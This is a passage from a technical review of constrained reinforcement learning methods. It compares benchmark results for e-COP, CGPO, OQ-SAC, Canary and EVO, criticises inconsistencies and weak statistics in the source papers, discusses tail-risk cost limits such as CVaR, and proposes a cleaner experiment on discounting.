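The comparison is fairer if both policies have the same cost. Suppose the robot could stand still for no reward and no cost. If it used CPO's policy in 71% of episodes and stood still in the rest, its expected cost would be 25 and its expected return 72.9, about the same as e-COP's. In PointReach, the same task with a simpler robot, CPO had a return of 89.2 at a cost of 33.3. Lowering the cost to 25 in the same way would reduce CPO's expected return to 67.0, well below e-COP's 81.5.

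The calculation is only illustrative, because the reward in these tasks depends on the distance to the goal and standing still may not earn exactly zero. A sounder method is to train each algorithm under several cost limits and compare the returns at equal measured cost.

### The Safety Gym protocol and its successors

Ray and colleagues' protocol for Safety Gym measures final return, final cost and cost rate, using episodes of 1,000 steps and a cost limit of 25. It ranks any agent that meets the limit above any agent that doesn't. If two agents both meet the limit after the same amount of training, one ranks higher only if it has a better return or cost rate and is no worse on the other measure. The protocol therefore leaves some pairs unranked, for example when one agent has a higher return but incurred more cost during training.

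They found that Lagrangian versions of PPO and of a trust-region method kept costs near the limit more reliably than CPO, which exceeded it on most tasks. They attributed CPO's failures to its approximations. Belouadah and colleagues cite the study as evidence that simpler first-order methods can match or beat trust-region methods.

Under this rule, a policy with a measured cost of 25.1 ranks below every policy at 24.9, even if the difference is noise. Researchers can allow a tolerance, but they should fix it before seeing the results because it can change which algorithm ranks first.

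Safety-Gymnasium, which Ji and colleagues released in 2023, keeps the limit on undiscounted episodic cost. Besides navigation, it has locomotion tasks in which a robot earns reward for moving forward and incurs cost for moving too fast. Belouadah and colleagues used nine of its tasks and added three measures of their own: how often the average cost exceeds the limit, how many epochs the policy takes to recover, and how much return it keeps while recovering.

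They count violations only after the first 30% of training. In the example with ten updates, this would lower A's violation share from 40% to 14%, because it leaves out the three largest violations. The measure is useful for judging stability late in training but not total harm.

The interquartile mean discards the highest and lowest quarter of the results. This prevents one lucky run from inflating an algorithm's return, but it can also hide a dangerous run. If five training runs end with costs of 20, 22, 24, 26 and 80, the ordinary mean is 34.4 and the interquartile mean is 24. With a cost limit of 25, the algorithm looks safe by the interquartile mean but not by the ordinary mean.

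### e-COP on eight tasks

Agnihotri and colleagues compared e-COP with seven other methods. For each task they did five training runs of 500 episodes, with 200 steps per episode. In Humanoid, a simulated human runs under a speed limit. The Circle tasks reward a robot for moving around a circle that extends beyond the safe area. In Grid the agent controls traffic lights, and in Bottleneck it controls some of the vehicles in merging traffic. Navigation has separate limits for hazards and pillars. In the Reach tasks, they made the goal impossible to reach before the episode ended, so that early arrivals couldn't shorten episodes.

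The next table compares e-COP with the best other method whose mean cost was within the limit. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Task (limit) | e-COP return | e-COP cost | Best other feasible method | Its return | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid (20) | 1,652.5 ± 13.4 | 17.3 ± 0.3 | FOCOPS | 1,734.1 ± 27.4 | 19.7 ± 0.6 |
| PointCircle (10) | 110.5 ± 9.3 | 9.8 ± 0.9 | P3O | 89.1 ± 7.1 | 9.9 ± 0.3 |
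| AntCircle (10) | 198.6 ± 7.4 | 9.8 ± 0.6 | P3O | 182.6 ± 18.7 | 9.8 ± 0.2 |
| PointReach (25) | 81.5 ± 10.2 | 24.5 ± 6.1 | PCPO | 73.2 ± 7.4 | 24.9 ± 5.6 |
| AntReach (25) | 70.8 ± 14.6 | 24.2 ± 8.4 | P3O | 73.6 ± 5.1 | 24.8 ± 7.3 |
| Grid (75) | 258.1 ± 33.1 | 71.3 ± 26.9 | PPO-Lagrangian | 276.3 ± 57.9 | 71.8 ± 25.1 |
| Bottleneck (50) | 345.1 ± 52.6 | 49.7 ± 15.1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 298.3 ± 71.2 | 41.4 ± 17.6 |
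| Navigation (10; 25) | 217.6 ± 11.5 | 9.6 ± 1.5; 23.7 ± 4.1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 175.1 ± 3.7 | 9.9 ± 1.9; 22.3 ± 2.1 |

e-COP has the highest return on five tasks. FOCOPS leads on Humanoid, P3O on AntReach and PPO-Lagrangian on Grid. The Navigation comparison is narrower than the others, because the paper has no results there for FOCOPS, PCPO or CPO.

Most of these differences are smaller than their uncertainty. On PointCircle, e-COP leads by 21.4, and combining the two intervals gives an uncertainty of about 11.7, so the lead is probably real. On AntCircle, its lead of 16.0 is smaller than the uncertainty of about 20.1. The same calculation supports e-COP's lead on Navigation and FOCOPS's on Humanoid, but none of the other five differences. This test is demanding for e-COP because the best of several noisy competing scores is likely to have benefited from luck.

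The intervals are also too narrow because Agnihotri and colleagues calculated them from the normal distribution, which underestimates the uncertainty when there are only five runs. The usual correction makes the intervals about 42% wider, but the three clear differences remain clear.

### Is a mean cost of 24.2 within a limit of 25?

e-COP's cost interval extends above the limit on seven of the eight tasks, all except Humanoid. On AntReach, the interval runs from 15.8 to 32.6, so the data don't show that the method's average cost is below the limit of 25.

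A stricter rule would accept a method only if its whole interval is within the limit. e-COP would then lead on Humanoid, because FOCOPS's interval reaches 20.3. IPO would lead on PointCircle and P3O on AntCircle. No method would qualify on the other five tasks. Under a looser rule with a 10% tolerance, CPO would lead on Bottleneck, with a return of 388.1 and a cost of 54.3.

Even a precise mean cost doesn't show how often training produces a feasible policy, which matters to a designer who will use one trained policy, not the average of five. An interval of ± 8.4 from five runs implies a standard deviation of about 9.6 between runs. If the costs are roughly normally distributed around 24.2, about 47% of the policies that e-COP trains on AntReach would exceed the limit. The share would be about 42% on PointCircle and close to zero on Humanoid. Baselines with similar means and intervals have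 the same problem, so this is little evidence against e-COP in particular.

### Inconsistencies in the e-COP paper

The paper gives two conflicting sets of cost limits for Navigation, and the result depends on which is correct. The results table and a figure give limits of 10 for hazards and 25 for pillars, but the appendix gives 25 for hazards and 20 for pillars. Under the appendix's limits, all five methods with results would break the pillar limit, since their pillar costs range from 22.3 to 24.6. e-COP's clearest win would then come from comparing infeasible policies.

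Agnihotri and colleagues also write that they don't compare e-COP with IPO because earlier studies had shown other methods to be better, but their results include a full column for IPO. The appendix describes two Safety Gym tasks, Goal and Button, that aren't among the eight. It also defines the cost for a robot moving on a plane as its speed. Under that definition, a cost limit of 20 over 200 steps would restrict the simulated human to an average speed of 0.1, though they describe the task as running as fast as possible. The cost may include a scaling factor that the appendix omits.

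Another experiment tested whether e-COP settings chosen under one cost limit also work under others (10 and 50 on Humanoid, 3 and 15 on PointCircle). The main text describes reusing the settings to train new agents, but the appendix describes testing an already trained agent. Success with new agents would be evidence that e-COP needs little tuning, while success with a trained agent would be evidence that a trained policy can adapt to a new limit.

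Training runs may also have been as short as 100,000 steps, which would favour algorithms that learn quickly, whatever their eventual performance. The search for each baseline's best discount factor is unreported, which adds further uncertainty.

### The summary claims and the table

According to the abstract of *e-COP*, the algorithm performs similarly to or better than the adapted discounted algorithms, and the table supports this. Among methods with mean costs within the limit, e-COP has the highest or second-highest return on every task. IPO is the only other method whose mean costs are within the limits on all eight tasks, and its return is lower than e-COP's on each.

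Some claims in the main text are too strong. Agnihotri and colleagues write that e-COP "still outperforms *all* other baselines with the least episodic constraint violation", but three baselines have a higher return while staying within the limit, and on Grid, CPO also has a lower cost (69.3 against 71.3). They also write that e-COP follows the limit almost exactly on Humanoid, but its cost there is 17.3 against a limit of 20, while FOCOPS has a cost of 19.7, closer to the limit, and a higher return.

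A smaller experiment bears on the reason for e-COP's results. On PointCircle and AntReach, with limits of 20, they compared fixed and adaptive damping:

| Method | PointCircle return | AntReach return |
|---|---|---|
| e-COP, β = 5, fixed | 150.5 ± 11.1 | 48.2 ± 3.5 |
| e-COP, β = 5, adaptive | 168.6 ± 14.3 | 58.6 ± 5.1 |
| e-COP, β = 10, fixed | 145.2 ± 12.2 | 53.2 ± 5.3 |
| e-COP, β = 10, adaptive | 165.3 ± 11.4 | 65.2 ± 8.1 |
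| P3O | 162.4 ± 14.7 | 61.1 ± 5.6 |

All four versions of e-COP are derived for a fixed horizon, but with fixed damping, e-COP had lower returns than P3O, a discounted method. With adaptive damping, its returns were about the same as P3O's. Deriving the method for a fixed horizon therefore gave no visible advantage by itself here, and the damping schedule seems to have mattered more.

The costs from this experiment need checking because they closely match costs in the main table, although the tasks and most of the methods are different. The PointCircle costs are 17.3 ± 1.3, 19.7 ± 0.6, 18.8 ± 1.5, 18.3 ± 1.4 and 19.1 ± 3.3. In the main table, the Humanoid costs of e-COP, FOCOPS, PPO-Lagrangian, PCPO and P3O are 17.3 ± 0.3, 19.7 ± 0.6, 18.8 ± 1.5, 16.3 ± 1.4 and 20.1 ± 3.3. Two entries are identical, and each of the others shares a number with its counterpart. A copying error in one of the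 tables is a plausible explanation.

### CGPO on four simulated robots

Dai and colleagues compared CGPO with six methods on four tasks in the Brax simulator, with five training runs each. PDO, APPO, CPO and CUP are discounted methods. CUP takes a step for reward and then moves the policy back towards the feasible set. The other two, SHAC-Lag and BPTT-Lag, use gradients through the simulator with a Lagrangian multiplier. BPTT-Lag differentiates through the whole episode, and SHAC-Lag through short windows.

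They measured the number of steps before the return settled at a feasible level, and the violation ratio, which is the share of updates near the cost limit that broke it:

| Task | Steps, CGPO | Steps, fastest baseline | Violation ratio, CGPO | Violation ratio, best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1.77 million | 2.32 million (SHAC-Lag) | 3.96% | 5.96% (CPO) |
| Reacher | 1.15 million | 1.98 million (CPO) | 14.29% | 30.68% (CPO) |
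| HalfCheetah | 2.02 million | 2.32 million (BPTT-Lag) | 7.31% | 18.33% (APPO) |
| Ant | 8.52 million | 9.29 million (CUP) | 6.44% | 9.54% (APPO) |

CGPO is best on both steps to convergence and violation ratio in all four tasks, a more consistent result than e-COP's. But steps to convergence doesn't measure the final return, so an algorithm that quickly converged to a mediocre policy would score well. Returns appear only as learning curves, and the violation ratios have no confidence intervals.

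The violation ratio also depends on how close to the limit an update must be to count and how large a margin is allowed before it is called a violation. Dai and colleagues don't specify either. In the earlier example with ten updates, if only costs from 20 to 30 count, A's ratio is 14%, because its three worst policies are excluded, and B's is 50%. Adding a margin of 1 reduces B's ratio to zero and reverses the ranking.

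Their table lists no violation ratio for CPO on HalfCheetah or BPTT-Lag on Ant. According to a note, these algorithms failed to find the best feasible policy and so made no updates near the limit. But the table also lists how many steps each took to converge at a feasible optimum, 5.81 million and 21.3 million respectively, which contradicts the note.

Reacher, in which a robot arm moves its fingertip towards a target, has a similar problem. The stated constraint is that the fingertip must not get too close, but the printed cost is the squared distance, with an upper limit of 400 per episode, which would instead keep the fingertip from straying too far. In CartPole, where the cart must stay away from the centre, the cost has a minus sign, so one may be missing from Reacher's cost.

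### Simulator gradients or the finite horizon?

CGPO differs from CPO mainly in using simulator gradients and in estimating undiscounted costs over a finite horizon. Comparing CGPO with SHAC-Lag and BPTT-Lag can't separate the effects of these two differences, because all three algorithms use the same undiscounted simulator gradients. The comparison instead tests how the algorithms use their cost estimates.

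Four of the methods form a rough grid, with two ways of estimating costs and two ways of handling the limit. Their violation ratios are:

| Task | Lagrangian, discounted (PDO) | Lagrangian, simulator gradients (SHAC-Lag) | Trust region, discounted (CPO) | Trust region, simulator gradients (CGPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 12.0% | 46.3% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| Reacher | 64.4% | 50.6% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
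| HalfCheetah | 74.6% | 65.9% | none | 7.3% |
| Ant | 51.8% | 57.5% | 24.6% | 6.4% |

CGPO's ratio is at least 36 percentage points lower than SHAC-Lag's on every task, so the method of handling the limit matters a great deal. It is also 2 to 18 points lower than CPO's on the tasks where both have a figure. With a Lagrangian multiplier, however, undiscounted simulator gradients help on two tasks and hurt on two, so better estimates seem to help consistently only when the update rule can use them.

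The grid has no column for methods that use a finite horizon without simulator gradients. The closest test is an additional experiment in which Dai and colleagues ran CGPO with an ordinary policy gradient, which uses sampled actions and the undiscounted total of each episode. Learning was slow and unstable, but the same noisy gradient had also given poor cost predictions in their estimation tests. It is a poor substitute for undiscounted advantages computed with a learned value network, so its failure is little evidence of whether finite-horizon estimates help.

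The choice of tasks limits what this comparison can show about discounting. In HalfCheetah and Ant, the cost of each step is the robot's speed. Once a robot runs at a steady pace, it incurs the same cost at every step, so its discounted and undiscounted costs are almost proportional. Discounting is most harmful when a policy can trade early costs for late ones, as in the earlier task with hazards in the first or last 25 steps, and a speed limit creates little opportunity for that trade.

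### More recent comparisons

Agnihotri's dissertation of December 2025 reprints the e-COP results with the same numbers, so it adds no new evidence about the algorithm.

The 2026 experiments of Belouadah and colleagues cover twelve methods but neither e-COP nor CGPO. They do allow a check on the older methods, all of which ran in the same library, OmniSafe, with a limit of 25. Here are the costs of CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on six of the nine tasks:

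| Task | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Car pressing buttons | 33.3 | 25.8 |
| Car driving to goals | 27.4 | 26.8 |
| Simple robot pressing buttons | 25.0 | 24.1 |
| Simple robot driving to goals | 26.9 | 22.0 |
| Ant | 19.6 | 24.3 |
| Humanoid | 18.3 | 25.5 |

On the four navigation tasks, PPO-Lagrangian had lower costs than CPO, which agrees with Ray and colleagues' 2019 finding. CPO had lower costs on the two locomotion tasks, so that finding doesn't extend to every kind of task. PPO-Lagrangian wasn't reliably feasible either, since it exceeded the cost limit on four of the nine tasks, although by less than 2 on three of them.

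Other rankings changed more. IPO was within the limits on all eight tasks in the e-COP experiments but over the limit on eight of nine here. On Humanoid, FOCOPS had the best feasible return in the e-COP experiments, 1,734 compared with 1,431 for PPO-Lagrangian. Here its return was 5,296 at a cost of 26.7, compared with 6,415 at 25.5 for PPO-Lagrangian. The studies differ in their cost limits, and probably in episode length and amount of training. Any of these differences could explain the reversals, so a ranking from one benchmark is weak evidence about the ranking on another.

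CSPO has the strongest results in this comparison. Its cost is within the limit on all nine tasks, and it has the highest feasible return on the four navigation tasks. However, its developers ran the experiments and chose its α separately for navigation and locomotion. The evaluation method also matters. CSPO's developers measured cost over the last 100 epochs of training and obtained 22.0 for PPO-Lagrangian on the task in which a simple robot drives to goals, whereas Tetteh and Fleming tested trained policies on a similar task and found costs about twice the limit.

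### An experiment that isolates the horizon

To measure the effect of the horizon, researchers should start with one algorithm, such as PPO-Lagrangian, and change only its cost estimates. Four versions would be enough for the main comparison:

| Version | Cost discount factor | Cost after the last step | Time input to the cost network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | Bootstrapped | No |
| 2 | 0.99 | Zero | No |
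| 3 | 0.99 | Zero | Yes |
| 4 | 1 | Zero | Yes |

Each version differs from the previous one in one way. Comparing versions 1 and 2 shows the effect of bootstrapping at the time limit, and comparing 3 and 4 shows the effect of discounting. The policy network should receive the time step in all four, so that no version can gain from time-dependent behaviour that the others can't learn. Removing this input from version 4 would show how much time-dependent behaviour helps. The reward estimates, the multiplier's update rule and the amount of data should stay the same, and each version should get the same number of tuning trials, using runs excluded from the results.

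Researchers can run a first test without any training. They take one policy and one batch of data, calculate the change in cost that each version predicts for a set of small updates, and then run the updated policies for enough episodes to measure the true change. This separates errors in the estimates from the effects of later training.

The training test needs tasks for which the predicted results differ. In the earlier task with three routes, where the limit is 12.5, a Lagrangian method with discounted costs should end with an average return of about 5, while an undiscounted one should reach 10. Spreading each route's cost evenly over the episode should remove most of the gap between versions 3 and 4, because discounting then lowers the cost of every route by the same proportion. If version 4 still wins by as much, something other than discounting explains the gap. Lengthening the episode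 from 200 to 1,000 steps while keeping the hazards at the two ends should widen the gap in the original task, because the late costs then add almost nothing to the discounted total.

The original SHAC method discounts rewards, so an even simpler test would be to put a discount factor back into CGPO's cost estimates and compare the result with the undiscounted version. Both versions would use simulator gradients and the same update rule.

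Five runs would be too few to detect differences as small as those seen so far. With a standard deviation of about 17, as in e-COP's returns on AntReach, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 would take about 44 runs per version. That many runs is practical in small tasks, which are also the easiest to design so that early and late costs compete. For each run, researchers should report the cost rate during training and the final return and cost on new episodes, so that readers can count how many trained policies are feasible.

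## What an average cost limit allows

The comparisons so far used mean episodic cost, which can hide very bad episodes. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy that has no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, well within a limit of 25, yet one episode in ten has a cost of four times the limit.

### Four kinds of limit

A designer can limit the average cost across episodes, how often costly episodes occur, the cost of every episode, or the cost of every step. Suppose each costly episode in the example contains 100 steps with a cost of 1 each.

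| Requirement | Result in the example | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean episodic cost at most 25 | 10 | Yes |
| At most 2% of episodes over 25 | 10% | No |
| Worst 10% of episodes cost at most 25 on average | 100 | No |
| No episode over 25 | 10 episodes over | No |
| No step with a cost above 0.5 | 1,000 steps over | No |

A limit on the share of costly episodes ignores how costly they are. If the ten bad episodes cost 1,000 each, the share would still be 10%. The average cost of the worst episodes reflects their size as well. It is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR):

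$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}F_C^{-1}(u)\,du$$

Here C is the cost of an episode, α is the share of episodes that count as the worst, and $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a share u of episodes does not exceed. Whether a policy meets a CVaR limit can depend on α. In the example, CVaR is 100 for the worst tenth of episodes, 50 for the worst fifth and 20 for the worst half, so the policy would meet a limit of 25 for the worst half but not for the worst fifth or tenth.

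A policy that keeps the total cost of every episode within 25 also meets the mean, probability and CVaR limits. Meeting a limit on the cost of each step doesn't guarantee that an episode stays within 25. A robot with a cost of 0.1 on each of 1,000 steps meets a per-step limit of 0.5, but its total cost per episode is 100.

Limiting each episode's cost also removes the incentive to choose randomly between an action within the limit and one that exceeds it. In the earlier one-step example, the best policy under a mean limit of 1 chooses action B half the time, so half its episodes have a cost of twice the limit. If every episode has to stay within 1, the best policy always chooses A, and its return falls from 2 to 1.

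When costs are never negative, a limit on their mean also restricts the tail, but only loosely. With a limit of 25, at most a quarter of episodes can have a cost of 100 or more, and at most one in 40 can have a cost of 1,000 or more. The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes (the CVaR at that level) can be at most ten times the mean, so a mean limit of 2.5 would guarantee a CVaR of at most 25, though possibly at a large loss of return.

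### How large the tails are

Tetteh and Fleming call a policy tail-safe if the worst 10% of its episodes cost at most 25 on average. To test this, they ran each trained policy for 100 new episodes and averaged the ten highest costs. In their first experiment, a simple robot drives to goals, does a harder version of that task, or presses buttons, with a new random layout in each episode. Two of the five algorithms they tested are Lagrangian versions of TRPO, a trust-region method, and SAC, which learns from stored experience.

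| Task | Algorithm | Training runs | Return | Mean cost | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| Goals | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| Goals | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| Goals | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| Goals | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| Goals, harder | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| Goals, harder | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
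| Buttons | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| Buttons | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

None of these results is tail-safe, and the worst tenth has costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Only CPO is safe on average. In the other eight rows, the mean cost already shows that the policies are unsafe, so the tail measure only adds how severe the problem is.

### Attempts to shrink the tail

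Tetteh and Fleming next tried four stronger kinds of constraint on the goal and button tasks, in 38 training runs, one per setting. One method predicted whether the robot could still avoid a violation and pursued reward only when it could. Another added the unused cost allowance to the state. A third adjusted the multiplier according to the highest costs in the last ten episodes. The fourth predicted a range of possible future costs for each state and action and penalised the upper end of the range.

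All four failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost grew, the return fell towards zero, but the cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130 on the goal task and between 200 and 420 on the button task.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards may lie in places the robot needs to cross, which makes it hard to penalise danger without also penalising progress. A robot that has stopped pursuing its goal could also come to rest inside a hazard zone and incur a cost at every remaining step. That would explain how return can vanish while the tail stays large, but they didn't test this explanation.

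OQ-SAC trains three reward networks and three cost networks. Each cost network predicts 16 quantiles of future cost, and the policy's penalty is based on the four highest. The penalty's multiplier is fixed for each task. To collect data, the method shifts actions towards those that might have a high reward and a low cost, given how much the networks' predictions differ.

The next table compares OQ-SAC with SAC-Lagrangian on four locomotion tasks, where each step above a speed limit costs 1, and four navigation tasks:

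| Task | OQ-SAC return | OQ-SAC mean cost | OQ-SAC worst 10% | SAC-Lag. return | SAC-Lag. mean cost | SAC-Lag. worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 0 | 3,255 | 308 | 597 |
| Hopper | 877 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 70 | 97 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 2.4 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 1.6 | 6.8 |
| Goals, harder | 4.6 | 58 | 358 | −0.2 | 55 | 475 |
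| Buttons | 1.2 | 99 | 397 | −2.6 | 45 | 245 |
| Buttons, car | −0.7 | 88 | 468 | −0.3 | 49 | 331 |
| Pushing a box | −0.1 | 20 | 204 | 0.0 | 8 | 76 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every training run on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, and in four of five on Walker2d. No method was tail-safe on any navigation task. The box task shows most clearly how a mean can mislead, because both methods had mean costs of at most 25 but tail costs far above 25. Tetteh and Fleming report that OQ-SAC's tail cost there was 10.2 times its mean. The ratio can't exceed 10, so the extra 0.2 probably comes from dividing rounded figures. With a ratio so close to 10, almost all the cost must have fallen in the worst tenth of episodes.

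The locomotion results don't depend on OQ-SAC's special features. The method remained tail-safe on HalfCheetah and Hopper without the shift in actions, and also when it penalised the mean of the predicted costs instead of the upper end. On Hopper, both simpler versions had higher returns than the full method.

Lowering an ordinary limit on mean cost also left no tail cost in some single runs. SAC-Lagrangian, trained with a limit of 10, did this on HalfCheetah with a return of 1,693, and PPO-Lagrangian, trained with a limit of 5, did it on Hopper with a return of 1,319. This can give up a lot of return, since OQ-SAC reached 2,868 on HalfCheetah, but a designer can try a lower limit without writing a new algorithm.

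### When the tail can be controlled

Tetteh and Fleming conclude that a designer can control the tail when a policy can reliably produce safe, high-return episodes. They looked for such episodes by running OQ-SAC policies for 200 episodes each. On HalfCheetah, every episode was safe, with a median return of 2,931. On Walker2d, 99.5% were safe, with a median of 2,962. On the harder goal task, safe episodes had almost no return. On the button task, some safe episodes had a high return, but only 7% of all episodes were safe.

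This answer is close to circular. A tail-safe policy with a high return must produce mostly safe episodes with a high return, so finding them in its test results explains little. The idea would be more useful if it predicted success, for example from the episodes of a policy that isn't yet tail-safe.

One of their own experiments offers a chance to check. They varied the number of hazards in the easier goal task, with one training run for each number and the multiplier held fixed:

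| Hazards | Return | Safe episodes | Return of safe episodes | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 28.0 | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | −0.4 | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 27.4 | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 27.7 | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 4.9 | 397.2 |

With one hazard, 90% of episodes were safe and had a high return, but the policy wasn't tail-safe. If the explanation is right, a larger multiplier should bring the tail below 25 without much loss of return. Tetteh and Fleming didn't report that test, which would also help distinguish the explanation from the possibility that locomotion is simply easier. They acknowledge that the tail was controlled in all of the locomotion tasks and none of the navigation tasks.

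Discounting may also explain some of the failures. OQ-SAC's cost networks use γ = 0.99 and bootstrap at the time limit, so the penalty applies to the tail of the discounted cost over an endless task.

### Keeping track of the allowance

Sootla and colleagues proposed Sauté RL in 2022 to keep every episode within its limit. It adds the unused share of the cost allowance, z, to the state. In the version that Tetteh and Fleming tested, the share starts at 1 and changes by

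$$z_{t+1}=z_t-\frac{c_t}{d}$$

where $c_t$ is the cost of step t and d is the limit. Once z is negative, a penalty replaces the task reward at every step.

The state needs to include the cost so far when the limit applies to every episode, but not when it applies only to the mean. Suppose a robot reaches a shortcut that would cost 15, and the limit is 25. If it has already incurred 5, then z, the fraction of the limit remaining, is 0.8 and the shortcut is acceptable. If it has incurred 20, then z is 0.2 and the shortcut would take it over the limit. A policy based only on the robot's position has to act the same way in both cases.

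The designer still has to choose the penalty. If the shortcut adds 10 to the return but has a 1% chance of taking the robot over the limit, a total penalty of 500 reduces the expected return by only 5, so the robot still gains on average by taking the shortcut. A penalty of 2,000 would reduce the expected return by 20 and deter the robot, but no penalty can prevent violations from starting positions that make them unavoidable.

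Tetteh and Fleming tried four combinations of allowance and penalty on the goal task. None produced a tail-safe policy, and the return collapsed, as it had with the other constraints. Since each combination had only one training run, this is limited evidence about Sauté RL itself.

### Limiting the probability of a costly episode

Another option is to limit the probability that an episode costs more than d to a small number ε. The direct way is to give each episode a new cost of 1 if its original cost exceeds d and 0 otherwise, then limit the mean of the new cost to ε. However, episodes that exceed d become rare as the policy improves. If 2% of episodes exceed d, a batch of 50 contains none about 36% of the time, and the algorithm then has no evidence of the risk.

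Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, use the mean μ and standard deviation σ of episodic cost instead, since every episode helps to estimate them. Their method, Canary, relies on Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance when μ is below d:

$$P(C\ge d)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+(d-\mu)^2}$$

Requiring the right side to be at most ε gives the constraint

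$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}-1\right)\sigma^2\le(d-\mu)^2$$

With ε = 0.02, the mean must be at least 7 standard deviations below the limit. In the running example, μ is 10 and σ is 30, so the mean is only half a standard deviation below the limit of 25. The inequality then bounds the probability that an episode's cost exceeds the limit by 0.8, but the true probability is 0.1.

This caution restricts the choice of policies. Suppose every costly episode costs 100 and the rest cost nothing. A 2% limit on the probability of a costly episode would allow one in 50, but the Cantelli constraint allows only about one in 790.

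To apply CPO's update to the variance, Canary needs to write the squared cost of an episode as a sum over steps. Without discounting, the formula is

$$C^2=\sum_{t}\left(c_t^2+2y_tc_t\right)$$

where $y_t$ is the cost incurred before step t. Three steps with a cost of 1 contribute 1, 3 and 5, which add up to 3² = 9. The state must include $y_t$, because the same unsafe step adds more to the squared cost late in a bad episode than early in a good one. If the policy can't meet the constraints in one update, Canary first reduces the mean cost and then the excess in the Cantelli constraint.

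Tangri and Calliess trained each method 30 times on three tasks with ε = 0.02. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs with a limited battery. In PointGoal, a simple robot drives to a goal among hazards. In IcyLake, an agent crosses a small grid with icy tiles. The alternatives below combine CPO with a CVaR limit or with the direct limit on probability. The second-to-last column gives the share of training runs that kept the probability within 2%, averaged over the second half of training.

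| Task | Method | Episodes over the limit | Runs within 2% | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| EcoAnt | CPO, CVaR limit | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| EcoAnt | CPO, direct limit | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| PointGoal | CPO, CVaR limit | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| PointGoal | CPO, direct limit | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
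| IcyLake | CPO, CVaR limit | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
| IcyLake | CPO, direct limit | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |

Canary had the lowest share of costly episodes on every task and the lowest return of these three methods. On EcoAnt, its return was 60% lower than that of the direct limit, which missed the 2% target by one percentage point. On PointGoal, the CVaR limit was as reliable as Canary.

Every training run of Canary on EcoAnt and PointGoal ended in violation of its own constraint. The constraint requires the mean cost to be at least 7 standard deviations below the limit, but in typical runs it was 6.1 below on EcoAnt and 5.0 below on PointGoal. Most runs still met the 2% target because Cantelli's inequality is conservative. The inequality didn't guarantee this result, since the runs didn't meet the constraint.

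Assuming that episode costs follow a bell curve would remove this caution, but it would be dangerous because a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation underestimates the probability of a high-cost episode on EcoAnt by a factor of about two million.

Canary's bound on violations during training doesn't cover the experiments either, because it has the same weaknesses as CPO's bound and because Tangri and Calliess used a cost discount factor of exactly 1.

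### Fitting a curve to the worst episodes

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, model the tail directly. Their method, EVO, takes the episodes that cost more than the mean and fits a curve to the amounts by which they exceed it. The curve is a generalised Pareto distribution, which extreme-value theory recommends for amounts above a high threshold:

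$$P(\text{excess}\le x)=1-\left(1+\frac{\xi x}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

In this formula, σ sets the scale of the excesses and ξ sets how slowly the tail thins out. EVO uses a quantile of the curve as a safety margin, so the predicted mean cost plus the margin must stay within d.

Suppose 40 of 100 episodes cost more than the mean, and the fit gives σ = 10 and ξ = 0.2. The margin must be about 7.4 to cover half of those 40. With a limit of 25, the mean cost must then stay below 17.6, and about 80% of episodes should stay within the limit. In the running example, all ten costly episodes exceed the mean by 90, so covering them would take a margin of about 90, and the policy would be far from feasible.

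High-cost episodes become rarer as the policy gets safer. EVO worked with as few as 10 samples for the fit on one task, but needed more than 20 on the goal task to meet the limit consistently. Gao and colleagues therefore add samples from earlier policies and multiply their costs by importance ratios. This can correct an average, but it distorts the tail of the distribution because it changes the costs themselves. For example, an old episode with a cost of 100 and a ratio of 0.5 is treated as having a cost of 50, even if no episode ever has that cost.

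Across eight tasks with six training runs each, EVO kept its average cost at or below 25 once it reached the feasible range, and its returns were similar to CPO's. On one task, CPO trained in 11 hours and 23 minutes and EVO took about half an hour longer, of which curve fitting took only 8 seconds.

There is much less evidence about the tail of EVO's cost distribution. The learning curves show average costs, and the claim of "zero constraint violations" refers to those averages. Gao and colleagues also report a normalised score, which divides the average return by the sum of a constant and the share of episodes over the limit. EVO clearly beats Sauté RL on this score in the goal task (0.275 to 0.192), but the two are almost equal on tasks with a speed limit. The score combines return and safety, so it doesn't show how bad the worst episodes were. The goal task would be a good place to test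 EVO's final policies for tail safety, since none of Tetteh and Fleming's policies were tail-safe there.

### Counting violations during learning

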